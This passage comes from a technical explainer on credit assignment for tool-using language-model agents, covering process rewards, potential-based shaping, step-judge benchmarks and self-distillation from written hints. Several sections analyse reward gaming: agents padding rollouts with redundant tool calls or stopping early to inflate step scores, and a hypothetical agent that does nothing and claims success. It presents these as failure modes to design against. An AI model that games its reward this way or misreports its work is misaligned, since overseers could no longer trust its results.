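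In *TRACE*, the credit for progress towards the known answer comes from log-probabilities. After each tool result, the frozen model, a copy of the agent before training, computes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given the record so far. The remaining gap d is minus that number, plus a small constant. The credit for the step that changes the gap from d_k to d_{k+1} is

δ_k = log(d_k / d_{k+1}).

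A search that halves the gap receives a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, at any point in the rollout. Going from 0.2 to 0.1 receives 0.69, while going from 5.1 to 5.0 receives only 0.02, although both reduce the gap by 0.1. A search that brings up a list of links may not change the gap until the agent opens one of them, so the method gives each step a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next few steps. This means the score does use some hindsight. The training program adds this credit to the GRPO advantage, which still depends on the final answer.

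### Results compared with outcome-based training

Zeng and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They compare an agent that receives separate credit for its search step with GRPO baselines that use one advantage for the whole rollout, based either on the outcome rewards alone or on the sum of outcome and step rewards. The agent with separate credit called the tool successfully every time and gave an exactly matching answer in 50% of cases. According to the paper's summary, the baselines failed to use the tool and matched exactly in only 20–30% of cases. One baseline received the same step rewards as the successful agent, so it seems to matter which step is credited with a reward, as well as whether the reward is given. But these rollouts have only two steps, and the only difficulty is learning to make one call.

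PRO-CUA has longer rollouts, of up to 20 steps in training and 30 in testing. Its closest equivalent to outcome-based training is imitating the agent's own successful rollouts, which selects rollouts by their final result but never learns from failures. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters completed in each of three sets of web tasks, as judged by GPT-5.

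| Training | WebVoyager (4B / 8B) | Mind2Web-Live (4B / 8B) | Online-Mind2Web (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 / 25.6 | 18.1 / 20.8 | 16.7 / 12.2 |
| Imitation of successful rollouts | 29.7 / 31.8 | 26.4 / 23.6 | 23.7 / 26.9 |
| Reference matching | 34.7 / 33.8 | 27.8 / 25.0 | 29.9 / 26.2 |
| Process reward model | 42.4 / 43.2 | 34.7 / 30.6 | 28.8 / 28.2 |

Agents trained with the process reward model did best in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the smaller agent on Online-Mind2Web, which did slightly better with reference matching. The process reward model's lead was largest on WebVoyager, the benchmark most similar to the training tasks.

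To separate the effect of score quality from that of the amount of data, He and colleagues also trained the smaller agent only on situations from successful rollouts, where reference actions exist. The agent then scored 34.7% on WebVoyager when trained with reference matching, and 36.6% and 36.8% when trained with two different judges. Most of the judge's lead in the full experiment therefore probably comes from its ability to also score situations from failed rollouts, which have no reference actions to match. No baseline used GRPO with a terminal reward, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain such training would have achieved.

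The main results for TRACE compare each model before and after training. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions over a fixed collection of documents, rose from 7.2% to 35.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 8.4% to 42.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These gains come from the whole training method, including the terminal reward and the training questions. *Klear-AgentForge* raised success on airline customer-service tasks from 32.0% after imitation training to 41.5% after reinforcement learning and merging several specialised models. The reinforcement learning combined exact matching with terminal reward, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of either.

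### How step scores create new artefacts

A step score rewards the agent before the task is done, which makes the scored action worth doing even when it doesn't help complete the task. Suppose the shop's training program gives 1 for a completed exchange and 0.1 for every valid tool call. Rollout B, which needs four calls, scores 1.4. An agent that looks up the same kettle twenty times without completing the exchange scores 2.0. In a group with two attempts of each kind, GRPO gives the failed attempts an advantage of +1 and the successful ones −1.

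Reducing the bonus only partly helps. To keep every failure below every success, the bonus times the maximum number of calls must be less than 1. For the search agent in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, which may make 300 calls, the bonus must be less than about 0.0033 per call. But when all attempts in a group fail, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and GRPO cancels the reduction when it divides by the standard deviation. Four failed attempts with 2, 4, 4 and 6 valid calls get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, whether a call earns 0.1 or 0.0001. The agent therefore learns to make more calls on tasks it never solves.

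Averaging the step scores removes the incentive to add steps but creates one to stop early. A kettle agent that finds the customer's account and then gives up has a perfect average, higher than that of rollout A, which has one bad step in five. Fan and colleagues observed the same pattern among the five models whose rollouts they collected. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up on difficult tasks before it could make more errors.

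Zeng and colleagues mention another remedy from work on mathematical reasoning. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that summing step scores led models to produce long-winded reasoning to get high scores. Their method, PURE, instead values a solution by its worst step, so twenty calls worth 0.1 each count for 0.1 in total. For agents, this rule has the weakness that one harmless slip, such as the call to the missing tool, determines the value of an otherwise good rollout.

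Each scoring method also misjudges some steps. Reference matching penalizes an agent that finds the customer by phone number if the reference used the email address. The search rule of Zeng and colleagues gives 0.5 when the answer appears in the results, but a short answer such as a year can appear there by chance. The rule also gives nothing to an agent that skips the search because it already knows the answer, so it teaches the agent to search even when it doesn't need to. Their limit of one search prevents padding by capping these rewards at 0.7 per rollout. PRO-CUA instead never adds up scores across steps, so an agent gains nothing from taking extra steps.

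### Potential-based shaping

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which extra rewards can guide an agent without changing what is best for it to do. In one of their examples, the rider of a simulated bicycle learned to go round in circles because it earned a reward for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away.

Their solution attaches a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s, and pays for changes in it. A step from state s_k to state s_{k+1} earns the extra reward

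F_k = γ Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k),

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. Over a rollout of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

F_0 + γF_1 + … + γ^(T−1) F_{T−1} = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state always has potential 0, the sum is −Φ(s_0). This depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every attempt and cannot change which behaviour gets the most reward.

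Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop earns nothing in total. Let Φ be 1 while the order holds the correct red kettle and 0 otherwise. An agent that writes the red kettle to the order earns 1, loses 1 when it puts the blue one back, and earns 1 when it writes the red one again, for a total of 1. A simple bonus for each correct write would have given it 2 for the same three steps. Looking up the same kettle twenty times leaves Φ unchanged, so it earns nothing.

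The guarantee requires that the potential Φ depend only on the state, not on the action that led to it, and that all final states have the same potential. For a language-model agent, the state strictly includes all the text so far, so it never repeats, because every call adds text. The cancellation still holds, but a useless call earns nothing only if Φ ignores the text that the call adds. A Φ computed from the shop's database ignores it, but one based on a judge's impression of the transcript may not. The guarantee also covers only which behaviour is best, not how quickly the agent learns it, so a poor choice of Φ can still slow down learning.

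The effect of shaping also depends on the update rule. If a developer adds the shaping rewards to the rollout's total and uses plain GRPO, every attempt at a prompt gets the same extra amount, −Φ(s_0). Subtracting the group's mean removes it, leaving the advantages unchanged. Shaping therefore has an effect only when the program attaches the rewards to steps. If each step receives the sum of all rewards that follow it, as in the step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* but without its normalisation, step k gets the final reward minus Φ(s_k). When Φ is a good forecast of success, it is the kind of critic that Pernot and Retault analyse, and subtracting it reduces the noise without favouring any action.

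TRACE has part of this protection. Its one-step credits add up to log(d_0/d_T), so redundant searches can't increase the total. But the final potential is not zero, so a rollout whose record makes the correct answer easy to predict earns credit even if the agent then gives a wrong answer. This is deliberate, as it rewards useful searches in failed rollouts, but it means the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell does not apply. Averaging over several steps also breaks the exact cancellation, as the paper acknowledges. Crediting each step only with its own progress and that of the next few also penalizes a step that looks like a setback but helps much later.

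### How accurate are step judges?

In AgentProcessBench, a judge model reads the complete rollout and labels each of the agent's steps +1 for correct, 0 for neutral or exploratory, or −1 for incorrect. After an error, every later step that depends on it also counts as incorrect until the agent corrects it. The benchmark contains 8,509 labelled steps from 200 tasks covering fact-finding, tool calls and customer service. Two experts labelled each rollout and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, which is a realistic ceiling for a judge. The experts could see labels suggested by three models, but a separate group working without them still agreed with the final labels on 84.1% of steps in a sample.

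| Judge | Steps labelled correctly (%) | First error located (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning (best open-weight Qwen or Llama model) | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |

These are six of the twenty models tested. The second column measures how often the judge found the step where the rollout first went wrong, or correctly found no error. This skill is arguably more important for credit assignment, and even the best judge failed in a third of the rollouts. The step figures look better partly because most steps are correct. A program that labelled every step +1 would be right about 63% of the time, judging by the averages that Fan and colleagues publish for each task type. Most of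 the smaller open models scored lower than that.

Fan and colleagues also examined the strongest proprietary model and the strongest Qwen model, and found that both gave +1 too often. Neutral steps were the hardest to judge. Whether a second lookup was useful may depend on what the agent does with it later, but the judges often counted such steps as progress. Training on their scores would therefore reward harmless detours, which terminal reward also fails to discourage.

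Training can make judges more accurate. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the labelled rollouts, with accuracy as the reward, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The benchmark contains five rollouts per task, so some of the improvement may come from testing on tasks the model saw in training, unless the split kept all rollouts of a task together.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge the history up to one step and two possible next actions, one right and the other a plausible mistake, so guessing scores 50%. It has 984 such pairs from four collections of tool tasks. Among 17 models, Claude-4.5-haiku scored 75.1%, GPT-5 74.4% and Gemini-2.5-flash 73.2%. Process reward models built for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49.2% and 52.8%, so skill at judging steps in those fields did not carry over to tools.

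A 4-billion-parameter judge scored highest, at 78.6%. Li and colleagues had trained it with GRPO on part of the data from two of the four collections. Two versions trained by imitation did much worse outside those two collections, while the GRPO version also improved there. Its lead over the large proprietary models comes from one collection, taken from BFCL, where it scored 86.4% and they scored 41–46%.

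Overlooking a tool's rules could explain why some judges did worse than guessing. In one BFCL example, the agent has to change folders before copying a file, because the copy tool accepts only names in the current folder. A judge that misses this rule will prefer the more direct but invalid call. But GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-haiku were also on the three-model panel that checked the labels. The panel kept pairs on which all three models agreed with the label, and people reviewed some of the disputed cases. This makes it hard to explain why the same two models disagreed with most of the BFCL labels as judges, so the figures may reflect the labels or the prompt as much as the judges' ability.

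### Noise in training and noise in selection

DeepSeek considered process reward models better suited to ranking answers than to training. He et al. argue almost the opposite, because a judge's wrong verdict does less harm in training, where it is a small part of an update that averages over many situations and candidates. If the judge chooses the agent's next action during a real task, a wrong verdict immediately becomes a wrong action.

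Suppose the judge approves good actions with probability a and bad ones with probability b. The expected difference in score between a good and a bad action is then a − b. If a is greater than b, averaging over enough samples will reveal this difference, and the number of samples required grows roughly as 1/(a − b)². With a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the scores consistently push training in the right direction. But if the same judge has to choose between one good and one bad action, with ties settled at random, it picks the bad one with probability (1 − (a − b))/2, or 25%. Leniency towards all actions does little harm in training, because it raises a and b together and GRPO subtracts the average score.

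The PRO-CUA results for the two judges support this last point. GPT-5-mini approved about half of the candidate actions, and Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model, approved more than 70%. Agents trained with one judge still ended within 0.2 percentage points of those trained with the other. This is one experiment on one set of websites, with at most ten rounds of training, and both judges were good enough to help.

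The argument covers random errors, but DeepSeek's concern about hacking is about systematic ones. If a judge accepts the smaller red kettle as readily as the right one, then a equals b for that mistake, and averaging won't correct it. If the judge prefers the smaller kettle, every update makes the agent worse. Training also changes which actions the judge sees, because the agent moves towards whatever the judge approves, so an error that was rare at the start can become common. A judge that isn't updated during training may then be much less accurate than its benchmark score suggests.

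Using a judge to select among candidates at run time does not always help. Li and colleagues tested different models as judges of eight candidates, and those that scored below 50% on the paper's benchmark often made the results worse than no selection. Fan and colleagues had judges choose one of eight complete attempts at research questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode as the judge, selecting by predicted final success gave 56.6% accuracy, and adding step scores to choose among the promising attempts gave 64.2%. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 77.4% of the questions. These percentages correspond to only 53 questions, so adding step scores produced four more correct answers. Selecting by the number of correct steps alone gave 50.9%, which suggests that step scores work better as a supplement to predicted success than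 as a replacement for it.

### Process rewards for failed rollouts only

One way to limit the damage from bad process scores is to keep them away from successful attempts. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* does this for agents that call tools. A language model checks each rollout against a list of criteria for partial completion, and the process score is the share of criteria met. The advantage is

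A_i = A_i(outcome) + 0.5 × A_i(process) if rollout i failed, and A_i(outcome) if it succeeded.

The program computes the process advantage only among the failed rollouts in the group. The paper argues that successful rollouts already meet all the criteria, so a process reward would count the same success twice. The score describes the whole attempt, so this method ranks failures without identifying the step that caused each one.

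In the kettle group, suppose rollout C, which chose the wrong size, meets three of four criteria, and D, which did nothing and claimed success, meets two. Their process advantages are +1 and −1. C's total rises from −1 to −0.5, D's falls from −1 to −1.5, and A and B keep their +1. D's false claim now receives three times the penalty of C's wrong size, and successful rollouts gain nothing from extra calls or impressive-looking steps.

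The method also produces a signal when every attempt fails. Four failures that meet 75%, 50%, 50% and 25% of the criteria get advantages of +0.71, 0, 0 and −0.71, where plain GRPO gives four zeros. Training therefore reinforces a failed attempt, and on tasks the agent never completes, it is trained only to meet the criteria. Even in a group with one success among eight, a failed attempt that meets clearly more of the criteria than the other failures can get a positive advantage, though a smaller one than the success gets.

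The published results don't show how much the design contributes. The agent's average on τ²-Bench rose from 32.5% to 82.5% after imitation training and reinforcement learning on only 64 hard tasks. But the starting model's official score is 81.2%, and the developers attribute the gap from their own 32.5% to different versions of the benchmark and its environment. The method would most plausibly help on tasks like these, which the developers chose because the agent often came close to succeeding.

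### Are step labels necessary?

Jia and colleagues prove a theorem about learning from total rewards. They conclude from it that any advantage experiments find for process supervision probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

A second result in the same paper explains how outcomes can provide step scores. Take any policy μ, for instance the agent before training, and let V(s) be its average final reward when it continues from state s. Score each step by how much it changes this average. If the tools behave predictably and the reward comes only at the end, the scores in a rollout add up to

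(V(s_1) − V(s_0)) + (V(s_2) − V(s_1)) + … + (R − V(s_{T−1})) = R − V(s_0).

This is potential-based shaping with V as the potential. The total of the step scores differs from the true reward R only by a constant, so the behaviour that maximises the step scores also maximises success. With unpredictable tools, the same holds on average. A program can estimate V without human labels or a judge by restarting the agent several times from each state and counting the successes. This takes a lot of computation, since eight restarts from each of ten states add 80 partial rollouts. It also requires resetting the environment to the middle of a task, which isn't possible with a live website or a real customer.

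The theorem on total rewards holds only if the data cover the right actions and one of the candidate reward models is correct. The total must also reflect everything that matters. An agent scored only on the final order will not learn the identity check, however many outcomes it sees. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on final answers alone was enough to get the answers right but not the reasoning.

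In the search experiment of Zeng and colleagues, the baselines failed to call the search tool. An agent that no longer searches produces no rollouts from which it could learn that searching helps. A reward of 0.2 for each valid call keeps searches in the data, although it doesn't measure whether a search was good. Once the agent searches reliably, the outcome reward could in principle teach it to search well.

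## How can a written correction change one decision in a long run?

A low score on step 3 of the kettle rollout makes the call to the missing "search variants" tool less likely, but it doesn't indicate which call should replace it. A written correction can name the replacement, as in "The shop has no tool of that name. Look the kettle up with the product tool." GRPO can't use this text because it works only with numbers. To train on written corrections, developers first have to convert the text into an advantage for each token.

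### From text to a weight update

Language models predict different text after reading a correction. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turned this into a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). One update works like this:

1. The model attempts a task x and writes an answer y, without any feedback.
2. A program collects feedback f, such as an error message, a failed test or a successful attempt at the same task.
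3. The program adds f to the model's context, and the model recomputes the probability of every token in y. It does not write a new answer.
4. The training program changes the weights so that the model without f predicts more like the model with f.

The model with the feedback in its context is called the *teacher*, and the same model without it is the *student*. Training one model to match another's predictions is called distillation, and here it is *self-distillation* because the teacher and student are the same model. If it works, the student makes the corrected choice in later attempts without seeing the feedback. In one example, a model had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model rescored its own code with this sentence in context, the probabilities fell mainly where the code set the end of the range, although the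 feedback contained no code.

The loss is

L = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, and π(· | …) gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The program holds the teacher fixed during the update. Otherwise the loss could also fall because the teacher had learned to ignore the feedback. Minimising this loss amounts to giving each possible token v at position t the advantage

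A_t(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) ].

Suppose the kettle agent is about to write a tool's name in step 3, and only three tokens are likely. "Search" begins the name of the missing tool, "get" begins the name of the real product tool, and "find" begins the name of the tool for looking up customers.

| Token | Probability without the correction | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
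| search | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| get | 0.30 | 0.85 | +1.04 |
| find | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The loss at this position is 0.60 × 2.48 − 0.30 × 1.04, or about 1.18. The agent wrote "search", and GRPO gave that token an advantage of +1.73 because the rollout succeeded. SDPO gives it −2.48, and also gives a positive advantage to "get", which the agent didn't write. If the correction doesn't change a token's probability, that token's advantage is zero. SDPO doesn't compare rewards between rollouts to calculate these advantages, so it also works when every attempt fails.

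In practice, Hübotter and colleagues compute the loss over the 100 most likely tokens and use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Their teacher is a slowly changing copy of the student, because training eventually diverged when the teacher changed as quickly as the student.

### SDPO's results

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. The feedback consisted of runtime errors, failed public tests and, if there was one, a successful attempt from the same group. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The scores come from private tests, half of which also served as the public tests during training. Both methods had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but the scores may overstate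 how well either model would do on new problems.

Written feedback explains only part of the gain. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the error and test output as feedback, 42.6% with only a successful attempt, and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's original answer to the teacher's context lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%, because the teacher stayed too close to that answer. Hübotter and colleagues also averaged SDPO's token advantages into one number per answer, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO, so some of the improvement comes from the richer feedback and some from assigning it to particular tokens.

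SDPO's lead over GRPO shrank with smaller models. It was slight for Qwen3-0.6B, and an older model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. A smaller model is worse at working out from an error message what it should have written, so the teacher's probabilities are less reliable. Mixing in GRPO's advantages, with a weight of 90%, helped Qwen3-0.6B considerably but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

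But the teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the task. Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on single problems that it almost never solved. The teacher's initial accuracy was zero on 78% of these, even with feedback. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the conversation. Apparently the teacher could improve individual tokens before it could write a whole correct program.

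None of these experiments involved an agent working through many steps. The closest was a task in which the model had to turn a request into the right tool call, with only successful attempts as feedback. After five hours of training with Qwen3-8B, SDPO scored 68.5% and GRPO 67.7%, but with Olmo3-7B, SDPO scored 62.1% and GRPO 65.0%.

### Applying a correction to a single step

In a long rollout, it matters where the correction goes. If the program inserts it at the beginning and rescores everything, the teacher may give low probabilities to every step after the mistake, because those steps follow from a choice the teacher would not have made. This may happen even if the steps were reasonable given the agent's situation by then.

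Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, avoids this by applying the correction only to the step with the mistake. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes the training of its coding model, whose rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program adds a hint to the context of that step that begins "Reminder: Available tools…" and lists them. The teacher then gives the missing tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one, and the program moves the student towards the teacher on that step alone. The whole rollout still receives its usual reward. In the kettle rollout, the exchange would therefore keep its +1.73, while the hint would counteract the same credit for the call to the missing tool. Cursor also used such hints for coding style and communication. The post doesn't compare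 training with and without the hints, so it doesn't show how much they improved the model.

*HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests the same principle. After a failed rollout, the model reads the complete record, picks up to three steps that contributed to the failure and writes a correction for each. The update then applies only to those steps. Yeo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on BFCL v3, the function-calling benchmark, and on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks across simulated apps. The table gives average success over four attempts per task.

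| Training | BFCL v3 (%) | AppWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 6.0 |
| GRPO | 31.6 | 7.5 |
| SDPO on the whole failed rollout | 30.8 | 9.7 |
| OpenClaw-RL, with feedback on every step | 28.3 | 7.7 |
| Correction of the first faulty step only | 36.3 | 16.5 |
| Correction of up to three faulty steps | 41.9 | 18.5 |

The comparison with SDPO is the most informative, because both methods use corrections written after the failure and differ mainly in how much of the rollout they update. The version of OpenClaw-RL in the table takes its feedback on a step only from what happened immediately afterwards, so it differs in both the content and the placement of the feedback.

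Yeo and colleagues also tested where to place a correction, without training the model. They inserted the same correction either at the start of a fresh attempt or just before the faulty step, after replaying the attempt up to that point. Compared with an attempt without feedback, the correction raised success on BFCL by 2.7 percentage points when placed at the start and by 8.7 when placed just before the faulty step. On AppWorld the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points. More than 60% of the faulty steps were the fourth or later, so a correction at the start often came three or more steps before the agent needed it.

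### Scores and hints from the same reply

Wang and colleagues' system, OpenClaw-RL, trains on the next state, meaning the reply or tool output that follows an action. A judge model rates the action +1, 0 or −1 several times, and the majority vote becomes its score. The judge also checks the next state for a usable correction, such as "You should have checked the file first", and condenses it into a short hint for the teacher's context. If the next state contains no correction, as with "thanks, looks good", the step gets only a score.

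Feedback from some environments rarely indicates what the agent should do. *AHEAD* (2026) points out that an error reply such as "Nothing happens" signals a failure but doesn't indicate what to do instead. At such steps, its method adds hints written by a language model.

Wang and colleagues add the two kinds of signal together in one loss for each token:

L = w_1 × L_GRPO + w_2 × L_distillation.

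By default both weights are 1. L_GRPO uses the score, which is the same for all tokens in the step, and L_distillation uses the difference between each token's log-probability with and without the hint. Some of these differences are extreme, so the program limits them to the range −C to C. With C = 1, the advantages for "search" and "get" in the kettle example become −1 and +1. The method also weights each token by the probability the student gives it, so that unlikely tokens have little influence.

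The judge writes several candidate hints, and the program chooses the one with the most *overlap*. For each position in the answer, it counts how many of the student's four most likely tokens are also among the teacher's top four, then adds up the counts. This favours hints the student can follow in small steps, but it doesn't check whether a hint is true. A hint that changed nothing would have perfect overlap, so the method depends on the judge to reject empty hints beforehand.

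Wang and colleagues tested the system with a simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher, each of whom preferred a certain style of answer. They counted the sessions needed until the agent's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row. When the three users shared one model, training with the combined loss took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Hints alone were slow at least partly because many of the users' replies contain no correction. With a separate model for each user, training with the combined loss took 15.0 sessions, about the same as two systems that store preferences in a memory instead of changing the weights (15.1 each). The preferences were simple to detect, such as avoiding bold text or including phrases like "well done!", so the results show that the agent learned habits quickly, but not that it made better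 decisions.

How hints were chosen made a large difference. In a repeat with a 32-billion-parameter model, it took about 12.5 sessions with hints chosen by overlap and 16.1 with hints chosen at random, which was no better than the 15.8 with scores alone.

Wang and colleagues also tested the evaluative half separately, by adding step scores to the outcome reward. Agents that call tools, tested on the 2024 problems of a mathematics competition, reached 0.25 with both and 0.19 with outcome reward alone. Agents that operate a screen, tested on the tasks they had trained on, reached 0.33 and 0.31 respectively. In another multi-step experiment with tools, scores and hints together did better than outcome reward, either alone or with step scores.

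A hint can also adjust how much credit an action gets instead of supplying a target. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two uses and notes that some methods combine them. One is SERL, from *What and When to Distill* (2026), in which a teacher model given the environment's feedback strengthens the outcome-based update on the actions that matter. SERL reached 90.0% success on the household game ALFWorld and 80.1% on WebShop.

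### What a wrong or leading hint teaches

The teacher's predictions depend on the hint, including its errors. If the correction in the kettle example named a product tool that doesn't exist, the teacher would raise the probability of that name, and the student would learn a new invalid call. A true hint can also do harm. Suppose it reads "the red kettle is item 4471". The teacher can now write this number before looking the kettle up, and the update pushes the student to do the same. The student would then have learned to guess an item number instead of searching for it, even when the next customer wants a toaster.

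Two papers report evidence of this kind of copying. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) found that trained students referred to "the given solution" even when tests gave them only the question. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher read complete reference answers with calculations in base 9. With a frozen teacher, 7% of the trained student's calculations were in base 9. When the teacher was gradually updated to match the student during training, the share rose to 89% at one of the slower update rates tested and 100% at the fastest. If the teacher saw only the final result, the share stayed below 4% at every rate. An updated teacher can therefore reinforce what the student has already copied from the context.

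Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, studied how much information to give the teacher in multi-step tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The untrained agent completed 27.2% of the test tasks. When the teacher read a full successful demonstration at every step, training lowered this to 22.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the teacher favouring actions that matched the demonstration, even when they didn't fit the student's situation. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that extra context can widen the gap between teacher and student without making the training signal more useful.

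A teacher that saw only the tool's response to each action raised success to 30.4%. The best result, 34.9%, came from a short diagnosis of each step that the agent itself wrote after reading the finished rollout. GRPO reached 33.2% with eight times as many rollouts and about twice the computing time, though the difference in success is small.

One example illustrates why the diagnosis helped. An agent invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, then called a tool to find the account by that name. The tool returned "user not found". The teacher given only this response mainly lowered the probability of the invented name, while the teacher given the diagnosis lowered the probability of choosing that tool. Across all steps with a wrong tool, the tool's name accounted for 2.2% of the difference between student and teacher when the teacher had only the response, and 37.6% when it had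 the diagnosis.

One of the researchers checked 75 diagnoses and rated 17.3% incorrect and 14.7% empty of useful content. Training still worked because the update only shifts the agent's probabilities towards those of a teacher given the hint, and doesn't treat the hint's proposed action as the right answer. When the agent instead learned to imitate the corrected actions directly, success was only 29.1%. As with step judges, training probably tolerates scattered errors better than repeated ones, such as the same misreading of a shop rule in every diagnosis.

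Better corrections produce better agents. In experiments by Yeo and colleagues, success on BFCL rose from 41.9% to 48.6% when a stronger model wrote the corrections. The form of the correction also matters. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes a critique by Kara and Ersoy that keeps the student's correct reasoning steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones. Giving the teacher this critique as context, instead of a reference solution, improved results by 5.3 percentage points.

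### When a better teacher makes the student worse

Even with a good correction, the update itself can go wrong. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that moving a student towards a teacher with a higher average reward can lower the student's own reward. Their paper, which the conference ICML 2026 lists, considers an idealised small update and the KL loss that SDPO starts from. The student's average reward then changes by

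−η × Cov( r, log(π_student / π_teacher) ),

where η is the size of the update, r is the reward, and the covariance is over the student's own answers. The update helps only if the answers that the student gives too often, compared with the teacher, tend to have low rewards. The teacher's higher average does not guarantee this.

The example has three possible answers. The last two columns give the change in the student's probabilities for η = 1 under the KL loss and under the proposed remedy. Actual updates are much smaller.

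| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change, KL loss | Change, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.128 | +0.250 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.643 | −0.400 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.515 | +0.150 |

The teacher's average reward is 0.325 and the student's is 0.275. The student gives the mediocre answer nine times as often as the teacher, so the KL loss sharply cuts that answer's probability. But each answer's change scales with its probability under the student, so most of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, which the student already gives half the time. With η = 0.1, the student's average reward falls to about 0.256.

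The kettle token, "find", shows a milder form of the same effect. The teacher and the student both gave it a probability of 0.10, yet the idealised KL update with η = 0.1 raises the student's probability to 0.112. Its advantage is zero, which is above the average of −1.18 at that position, so it gains part of the probability that "search" loses.

The remedy adapts DAgger, an older method for imitation learning in which an expert advises the learner on situations that the learner itself has reached. The new method, DistIL, uses the cross-entropy loss

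−Σ_v π_teacher(v) × log π_student(v).

In the idealised case, the new probabilities are π_student + η × (π_teacher − π_student), which moves the student straight towards the teacher. The average reward therefore rises by η times the difference between the teacher's average reward and the student's. In the example, it rises from 0.275 to 0.280, and in the kettle case "find" stays at 0.10. But the remedy cannot filter out the teacher's mistakes. The bad answer still becomes more likely because the teacher gives it more often than the student does.

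Agrawal and colleagues identify another weakness in self-distillation. SDPO compares student and teacher at each token separately, so it doesn't penalize an early choice for disagreements that appear only later. DistIL adds a term that makes a token less likely if the student and teacher differ widely afterwards. In a constructed two-step problem, a full update that accounts for later disagreement raises the average reward from 1/3 to 2/5, while the token-by-token update leaves it at 1/3. The full update works here because it steers the student away from a first move that leads to disagreement, and the reward happens to be on a different move. If the reward had been on the avoided move, the same update would have lowered the average reward to 1/5.

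DistIL's measured gains over SDPO are modest. On LiveCodeBench v6, DistIL solved 48.2% of the problems, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%, so DistIL's lead over SDPO is about two problems out of 131. On four sets of science questions, with Qwen3-8B after five hours, DistIL averaged 76.1% and SDPO 73.0%. SDPO's gains show that the failure in the three-answer example doesn't have to dominate in practice. All of these tests used single answers, so they don't show how DistIL would perform on an agent's long rollouts.

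The guarantee also assumes that the student can move towards the teacher's predictions using only its own context. A hint that contains item number 4471 violates this assumption, because the student can predict the number from the customer's request only by memorising it.

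## What does a failed tool call teach an agent?

The "unknown tool" error in step 3 of the kettle rollout is easy to learn from. It arrives immediately and shows exactly which call was wrong, so a short hint can correct the mistake. Other tool failures are harder to interpret. An error may result from a mistake several steps earlier or from a server that was briefly down, and some of the worst calls return no error.

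### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | In the kettle task | What comes back | What the reply reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The agent leaves a bracket open in its call to the product tool | A parsing error | The format is wrong and nothing ran, but the choice of tool may have been right |
| Missing tool | The agent calls "search variants" | "Unknown tool" | The shop has no tool of that name |
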